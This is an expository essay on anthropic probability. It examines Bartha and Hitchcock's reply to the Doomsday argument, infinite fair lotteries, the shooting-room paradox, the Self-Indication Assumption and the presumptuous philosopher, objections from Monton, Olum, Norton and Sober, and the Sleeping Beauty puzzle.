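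Bartha mentions non-standard probability as one way to avoid the loss, and in 2004 he developed another. Perhaps you have no fair price for a bet on ticket 7, since any positive price is too high and zero is too low. You could still think it fair to receive a dollar if ticket 7 wins and pay a dollar if ticket 12 wins. This makes the two tickets equally likely without giving either a probability of its own, so there are no probabilities to add up and countable additivity doesn't apply.

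Bartha does not discuss the Doomsday argument there, but his method would be enough to handle the standard example, even with an infinite pool of possible people. Doom later has places for 1,000 times as many people as Doom sooner, so your existence favours Doom later by 1,000 to 1, even though your chance of existing has no defined value under either hypothesis. Your birth rank then cancels that factor, as before.

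Relative chances have a paradox of their own, which Bartha credits to the philosopher John Norton. The odd-numbered tickets should together have a probability of 1/2, and tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on should together have a probability of 1/4. But both lists are endless, so you can renumber the tickets so that the second group receives all the odd numbers, and the same tickets now seem to have a probability of 1/2. Bartha concludes that the order of the tickets matters, and allows swapping a finite number of them or shifting the whole list along, but not renumbering them arbitrarily.

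Alexander Pruss (2022) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He holds that order can't matter in a truly fair lottery, and is increasingly attracted to a proposal by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. The proposal assigns probability zero to every finite set of tickets, probability one to every set that leaves out only finitely many, and no probability to any other set. On this view, the probability of drawing an odd number is undefined.

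Others have continued to use infinitesimals. Wenmackers and Horsten (2010), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, use non-standard analysis to extend the idea of a fair lottery from finite to infinite sets of tickets. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) defines the probability of a set as the "number" of tickets in it divided by the infinite number of all tickets. Such constructions involve an arbitrary mathematical choice, which can greatly affect the probability of some sets of tickets. Pruss (2014), in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries*, objects that no infinitesimal is large enough to be the probability of a single ticket. Wenmackers (2023) still thinks a fair infinite lottery may make sense if we allow several theories of probability, each with its own range of use.

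George's comparison of one group with another avoids most of this dispute, because the third group has ten times as many places as the second in any order and the comparison doesn't depend on the probability of an infinite set. The figure of 157/162 is harder to defend.

### What George can expect to learn

Suppose George has his draft number on a card in his pocket. Whatever the number is, he will be certain once he reads it that the game ends, and he knows this before he looks. Yet with equal chances, he is 97 per cent sure until he looks that the game will never end.

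Nothing like this can happen in the finite case. The amnesiac who did not know their birth rank could average over everything they might learn and get back the probability they started with. Countable additivity guarantees the same match for infinitely many possibilities, but without it, the two can differ. George violates Reflection, a principle many philosophers accept, which says that your opinion now should match what you expect it to be later.

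McCutcheon found a numerical version of the problem, which concerns the chance that George survives and the next group dies. From the dice alone, that chance should be 35/36 × 1/36, or about 1 in 37. On Bartha and Hitchcock's figures, it is 5/162 × 9/100, or 1 in 360. They accept the dice probabilities for George's own roll, so they need a reason not to accept them for the next one.

The discrepancy comes from the cap on the number of rounds. In a capped game with equal chances, George is about 90 per cent likely to be in the last permitted round, after which nobody rolls again. Multiplying 1 in 37 by the remaining 10 per cent or so gives 1 in 360. Leslie's game has no last permitted round, but Bartha and Hitchcock take their probabilities for it from games that have one. In *Snake Eyes Cross Examination*, Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023) faced the same challenge from a mathematician they had hired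 to adjudicate a prediction market on the doubling version, who asked why an infinite game should behave like the limit of finite ones.

George's own chance of dying comes out at 1/36 whether you raise the cap or use countably additive priors that come closer and closer to equal chances. Tracy's answer depends on the method. Raising the cap gives her 0.9, but countably additive priors give her 1/36 however flat they become. So 0.9 seems to be as much a product of the method as a fact about the game.

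The late philosopher of science Colin Howson saw a wider problem for anyone who drops countable additivity. His *Beyond finite additivity* (2024) discusses a paradox due to the mathematician Lester Dubins. In a simple version, someone tosses a fair coin to decide how to choose a whole number. On heads, 1 has a probability of 1/2, 2 has 1/4, 3 has 1/8 and so on. On tails, they hold de Finetti's lottery. Whatever number you see, it had a positive probability on heads and zero on tails, so you become certain of heads. You could have predicted this before the toss. Howson argues for a rule weaker than countable additivity that blocks the paradox, but it also forbids de Finetti's lottery. *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) instead rejects conditionalisation as a general rule once countable additivity is dropped. Either remedy would undermine the 1999 solution,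 which assigns equal chances over an infinite population and then updates on George's call.

The Doomsday argument has the same difficulty if one of the hypotheses is that humanity never ends. Under SSA, every birth rank would have a probability of zero in an infinite human race, so learning yours would refute that hypothesis. *The Doomsday Argument, Consciousness and Many Worlds* reports that Leslie and Bostrom suggested using an infinitesimal probability instead, but that would still leave the hypothesis with almost no chance. Bartha and Hitchcock's approach does better. If N and M are infinite non-standard numbers, N/M × 1/N is still 1/M, so learning your birth rank only cancels the support your existence had given the hypothesis.

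### When the simple calculation is enough

McCutcheon argues that the shooting-room paradox arises because the average number of players is infinite. Each round multiplies the total number of players by ten, while the game is only slightly less likely to reach that round than the one before. To test this, he reverses the rule so that a group survives only on a double six. The average number of players is then about 1.35, and the paradox disappears. A player gives themselves a 1/36 chance of surviving, which equals the average of the chances they should give after learning how many people played. With groups of these sizes, the average number of players is infinite whenever each group's chance of surviving is 1/10 or more.

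This also limits how often the Doomsday argument needs non-standard probability. The formula Kopf, Krtouš and Page use to adjust for your existence works for populations with no upper limit, provided that E₀, the average total you expect, is finite. This requires the probabilities you assign to larger totals to fall fast enough. If each tenfold increase in the number of humans is a twentieth as likely as the one before, E₀ is finite and the ordinary cancellation holds. If each is a fifth as likely, E₀ is infinite and you face George's problem.

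## Is one's existence evidence for a large population?

The cancellation depends on the premise that your existence favours a larger population in proportion to its size. Leslie and Bostrom reject this premise. Most responses to the 1999 paper focus on the premise, which several other writers also accept, with little discussion of how Bartha and Hitchcock reach it.

In a note to his 2001 paper, Bostrom listed both of Bartha and Hitchcock's papers among those that adopt the Self-Indication Assumption to defeat the Doomsday argument. His online archive, *The Doomsday Argument*, describes the 1999 paper as "the self indication assumption once again". In *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, he even grouped them with Eckhardt, who thought birth rank was never evidence about doom.

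The assumption's supporters classified the paper the same way. Olum named Bartha and Hitchcock among its defenders, and Monton included them in what he called "Dieks's reply". But Bostrom and Ćirković wrote in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that everyone before Olum had been satisfied with showing that the two effects cancel, and that only he had tried to answer objections to the assumption itself.

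Those objections matter because the pool model isn't specific to humans. If your chance of existing is N/M when N counts people, it should also be N/M when N counts all the observers in the universe. The assumption then applies in cases where you have no birth rank to cancel its effect. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom argues that the assumption seems attractive only when combined with the Doomsday argument.

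### The presumptuous philosopher

Suppose that in 2100 physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. The universe is finite on both theories, but it contains a trillion trillion observers on T1 and a trillion trillion trillion on T2. Theoretical considerations favour neither, so the physicists think them equally likely and prepare a simple experiment that will refute one of them.

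A philosopher then tells them that the experiment is unnecessary. T2 has a trillion times as many observers as T1, so by the Self-Indication Assumption it is already about a trillion times more likely.

Bostrom doubts that the Nobel committee would be impressed. He can't see a relevant difference between this case and the Incubator, so if the philosopher is wrong, nobody who wakes in a cell should favour the larger population either. In his more extreme version of the Incubator, a wheel of fortune has one chance in a thousand of creating a million people, and otherwise creates one. By the philosopher's reasoning, you should be about 99.9 per cent sure on waking that it created the million, even though nothing you can see from your cell conflicts with your being the only person there.

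Knowing your human birth rank doesn't help the philosopher, because to favour T1 you would need to know your rank among all observers, including any extraterrestrials. Being about the 60 billionth human might be evidence that species like ours tend to die out early, but it isn't evidence of how many species there are. If the choice is between a finite universe and an infinite one, the Self-Indication Assumption makes you certain of the infinite one. Bostrom thinks nobody should be able to settle this without empirical research.

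Bostrom finds fault with the hypothetical approach that Bartha and Hitchcock rely on. If a messenger picks one possible person at random and then discovers that this person exists, the discovery favours a populous world, because the messenger could have found that the person doesn't exist. But you could never have learned that you don't exist, so Bostrom leaves merely possible people out of the pool.

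Olum has a good reply to this, although he did not present it as one. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten billion people on tails and a smaller number, N, on heads. If N is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. On the view of Leslie and Bostrom, the probability of heads is one half whenever N is at least one, but zero when N is zero. On Olum's view, it shrinks steadily as N falls, and is already about one in ten billion when N is one. Bostrom accepts that existence counts against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, but says "that's as far as it goes". His position is consistent, but the sudden drop shows that your existence can be evidence even though you could never have learned that you didn't exist.

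### Olum's replies

Olum first denies that the philosopher is being absurd. If everyone agreed on a theory with many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, you would almost certainly live in a large one, because nearly everybody does. Olum thinks you should reason the same way when only one of the universes exists and you don't know which. Bostrom rejects this step from actual people to possible ones.

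Olum also suggests that the two theories may not start out equally probable. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, which suggests that you give the promise less than a 10 per cent chance. You would also refuse if the stranger promised ten million dollars, so you must think that chance is below one in ten million. Your trust has to fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises, or you would hand over your dollar for a large enough promise.

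The same may be true of cosmology. Olum imagines a crank who believes that every planet has an enormous number of copies "on other planes". Unless the theory's prior probability is correspondingly tiny, the Self-Indication Assumption will make it almost certain. If a universe twice as large should always have half the prior probability, the lower prior cancels the advantage of having more observers, and T1 and T2 are equally likely.

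Monton points out that this changes the example, in which the physicists are indifferent between the theories. Bostrom and Ćirković make the same objection. They add that Occam's razor is a reason to avoid multiplying independent assumptions, not to avoid positing a large quantity of matter, and that cosmologists show no preference for small universes, since many of them think the real one is infinite. They think Olum wants the Self-Indication Assumption in order to block the Doomsday argument, and then a new prior in order to block the consequences of that assumption.

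They also devise a sequel in which the penalty on size doesn't help. Physicists are choosing between T3 and T4, which give the universe the same size, but T4 makes observers a trillion times more common. The philosopher therefore declares T3 all but refuted. The physicists offer a bet that pays him $1,000 if their experiment favours T4 and costs him $10,000 if it favours T3. He accepts and loses. The experiment had only one chance in a million of misleading them, but its result lowers his odds on T4 only from a trillion to one to a million to one, so he takes the same bet again when they propose to repeat the experiment.

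A penalty on the number of observers would deal with this case, but it would also bring back the Doomsday argument, so it is incompatible with Bartha and Hitchcock's conclusion. In the standard example, the penalty would raise the odds on Doom sooner from 1:19 to 1,000:19. Your existence would reduce them to 1:19, and your birth rank would then raise them to 1,000:19 again, a probability of 98 per cent.

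McCutcheon's *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* raises a separate objection. If your expected number of observers is infinite, the Self-Indication Assumption makes you certain that the true number is larger than any given figure. Olum therefore needs the expected number to be finite, and McCutcheon doubts that anyone has good grounds for assuming this about the whole universe.

### Monton's second shift

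Monton agrees with Bostrom that the philosopher's position is completely unreasonable, but thinks the philosopher has forgotten to apply the Doomsday argument. Monton holds that the argument needs only some property that you know you have and that the same number of people can be expected to have on either hypothesis. This property need not be a birth rank.

Monton's own example is the property of being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, from 20:41 to 20:42 GMT on 9 April 2002. One person had this property whether humanity ends sooner or later. By SSA, Monton is 1,000 times more likely to be that person if Doom sooner is true, which gives the usual Doomsday shift. If T1 and T2 agree about how many observers live in our region of space, a similar property should favour T1 by a trillion to one. This would cancel the philosopher's advantage for T2, and the physicists could go ahead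 with their experiment.

Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, replies that Monton's argument implicitly uses knowledge of birth rank and depends entirely on it. In Monton's example, anyone who knows that the year is 2002 also knows that they are among the first 200 billion humans. Bostrom replies in his archive that everybody comes from some planet or region. If Monton's reasoning worked, every observer in the universe would have a reason to favour T1, whatever their evidence.

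The pool model helps to show what has gone wrong. Suppose that, on a given theory, n observers have exactly your evidence. Your chance of existing and being one of them is

(N/M) × (n/N) = n/M

The total population N cancels out, leaving n. In the Doomsday case, n is one on both hypotheses, since only one person has your birth rank. But T2 describes a universe with a trillion times as many places that might look just like ours, so n should be larger on T2. Monton can stipulate that the theories agree about our region, but he can't tell from what he observes which of these similar regions is his.

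Very detailed evidence doesn't solve this. McCutcheon adds up the expected number of observers over every possible body of evidence. The total is a trillion trillion for T1 and a trillion trillion trillion for T2. The kinds of evidence for which both theories predict the same number of observers can therefore account for at most a trillion trillion observers, so if T2 is true, no more than one observer in a trillion has the kind of evidence Monton needs. This seems decisive against Monton. It doesn't affect Bartha and Hitchcock's arithmetic for humans, but they still face the presumptuous philosopher problem if they apply their premise to the whole universe.

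### Chances and theories

McCutcheon's own solution treats chance events differently from rival theories. Suppose that every civilisation in an infinite universe tosses a fair coin when its population reaches 200 billion. It dies out on heads and goes on to 200 trillion on tails. As in Bostrom's universe with equal numbers of small and large civilisations, the evidence from one's existence and the evidence from one's early rank then cancel. But T1 and T2 are different claims about how the universe works, and McCutcheon thinks that the number of observers shouldn't affect your choice between them.

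Leslie conceded part of this. In one of his examples, God fills a small room with people and then creates 90,000 times as many in a second room unless two dice land double six. Leslie says that finding yourself in the small room is a reason to expect double six if you suspect that the dice are loaded, but not if you know that they are fair and that nothing determines how they fall. He attributes the difference partly to indeterminism, but McCutcheon thinks that it depends only on whether you know the true chances.

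Leslie drew his objection to the Self-Indication Assumption from astronomy. L. S. Marochnik proposed that planets form only in a narrow band at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, roughly where we are. Our location looks like good evidence for his theory. But under the Self-Indication Assumption, a rival theory with planets everywhere starts with an advantage because it predicts more observers, and our being in the band only removes that advantage. Olum accepts this result and admits that it is "quite counterintuitive". McCutcheon would accept it if half of all galaxies had planets everywhere and half had them only in the band, but Marochnik's theory is presumably true of every galaxy or of none.

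Human extinction involves both kinds of uncertainty, because rival theories can disagree about what share of species like ours die out early. McCutcheon's reconstruction of Carter's argument starts from that disagreement, so the cancellation is incomplete. In his examples, the probability of Doom sooner rises from 50 per cent to between about 66 and 97 per cent, depending on how you spread your uncertainty about the share. His view that theories deserve separate treatment rests on the intuition that the philosopher is presumptuous, and he doesn't claim to have proved it.

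Bostrom avoids both the Doomsday argument and the Self-Indication Assumption in another way, by applying SSA to moments of people's lives and letting the reference class vary with what you know at the time. If the class needn't include people who know they live much later than you, your early rank may not be surprising on either hypothesis. He therefore considers the Doomsday argument inconclusive, and thinks avoiding it is no reason to accept the Self-Indication Assumption.

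Ćirković agrees that the assumption is ad hoc. No method is generally accepted, and the 2026 paper by Brewer, Lewis and Goodman adds another.

### Rejecting random sampling

Bartha and Hitchcock accept SSA, as do Bostrom, Olum and Monton. Sober rejects it in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, where he cites the 1999 paper on a minor point and thanks Hitchcock for comments. He thinks an urn is a good model only where a real chance process is at work, and that no such process assigned him a random place in human history.

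Sober also thinks the assumption makes testable predictions. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later. Suppose both began at the same time and still exist. If his date of joining were a random sample from each organisation's lifetime, an earlier date would be evidence of a shorter life, so the Numismatic Association should tend to disband first. Sober sees no reason to expect this, unless his joining somehow started a process that would later end each organisation.

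This is a weaker test than it sounds, because Sober relies on what he expects to happen, not on a survey of organisations. Bostrom could also reply that we already know much about how long organisations last. He makes a similar point about applying the Doomsday argument to a person's own lifespan, where knowing how long other people live cancels the effect.

If Sober is right, Bartha and Hitchcock's premise is harder to defend. Without SSA, birth rank no longer raises the probability of Doom sooner, but your existence would still reduce it from 5 per cent to about 0.005 per cent. Someone persuaded by Sober should therefore reject the existence step too, because it is no more based on a real lottery than SSA is. Their probability would stay at 5 per cent throughout, as Eckhardt's did.

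Norton's *Cosmic Confusions* (2010) objects more generally to using probability where we have no evidence. If you spread probability over many possibilities, each gets a very small share. But you should also give a very small probability to something you have strong evidence against, so you can't tell the two situations apart from the number alone.

Norton thinks that if you know nothing about a quantity, changing the scale you measure it on shouldn't change how you distribute support. You have no more reason to put the quantity between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1. You also know nothing about its square root, so you have no more reason to put the root between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1. This means the quantity's being between 1 and 4 gets the same support as its being between 0 and 1. So the ranges 1 to 2 and 1 to 4 get the same support, although the second contains the first. Probabilities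 can't represent this unless the range from 2 to 4 has probability zero.

In Norton's version of the Doomsday argument, a process lasts T years and we find ourselves in one of them. The usual likelihood of our being in any particular year is 1/T. Norton says that this depends on T only because the probabilities of all the years must add up to one. Without that requirement, learning how long the process has already lasted rules out earlier end dates and favours none of the later ones. The same objection applies to both factors, N/M and 1/N, in the reconstruction of Bartha and Hitchcock's reply.

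Norton remarks that a deck of cards doesn't give the ace of hearts a probability of 1/52 until somebody shuffles and deals. But if that is right, a prisoner in Bostrom's dungeon, where ninety of the hundred cells are blue, would apparently have no basis for being 90 per cent confident that their own cell is blue unless somebody had assigned the cells at random. Many people will find that harder to accept than SSA.

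### Sleeping Beauty

Hitchcock returned to this kind of reasoning in 2004 with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. The puzzle is how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads.

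| Beauty's view | Probability of heads on waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The halfer reasons like a defender of the Doomsday argument, starting with a probability of one half for heads and then treating an early day as evidence for the shorter series of wakings. The thirder reasons like Bartha and Hitchcock. Tails leads to twice as many wakings as heads, so waking favours tails by two to one, and learning that it is Monday makes the odds even again.

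Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, thought the argument for 1/2 looks stronger at first, but defended 1/3. He used a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets made at different times that each seem fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. In a simple reconstruction, Beauty accepts a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Each time she wakes, a halfer should also accept a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she loses $5 overall in either case. A thirder would want the waking bet to win $20 on heads. She would then finish $5 up if the coin landed heads, so the loss is no longer certain.

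Beauty makes the waking bet twice on tails and only once on heads, so her loss may come from the number of bets rather than her opinion. Bradley and Leitgeb argued that Hitchcock's argument fails. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find their criticism unconvincing but have other serious worries about it, and construct a new Dutch book argument for 1/3. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that 1/3 satisfies the standard Bayesian principles once the problem is set up correctly.

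Even if 1/3 is the right answer, it only partly supports the 1999 premise. Beauty can bet on Sunday because she already exists, but nobody can bet before being born. She also knows the chances of the coin she is uncertain about. McCutcheon finds 1/3 plausible but still thinks the philosopher should let the physicists do their experiment.
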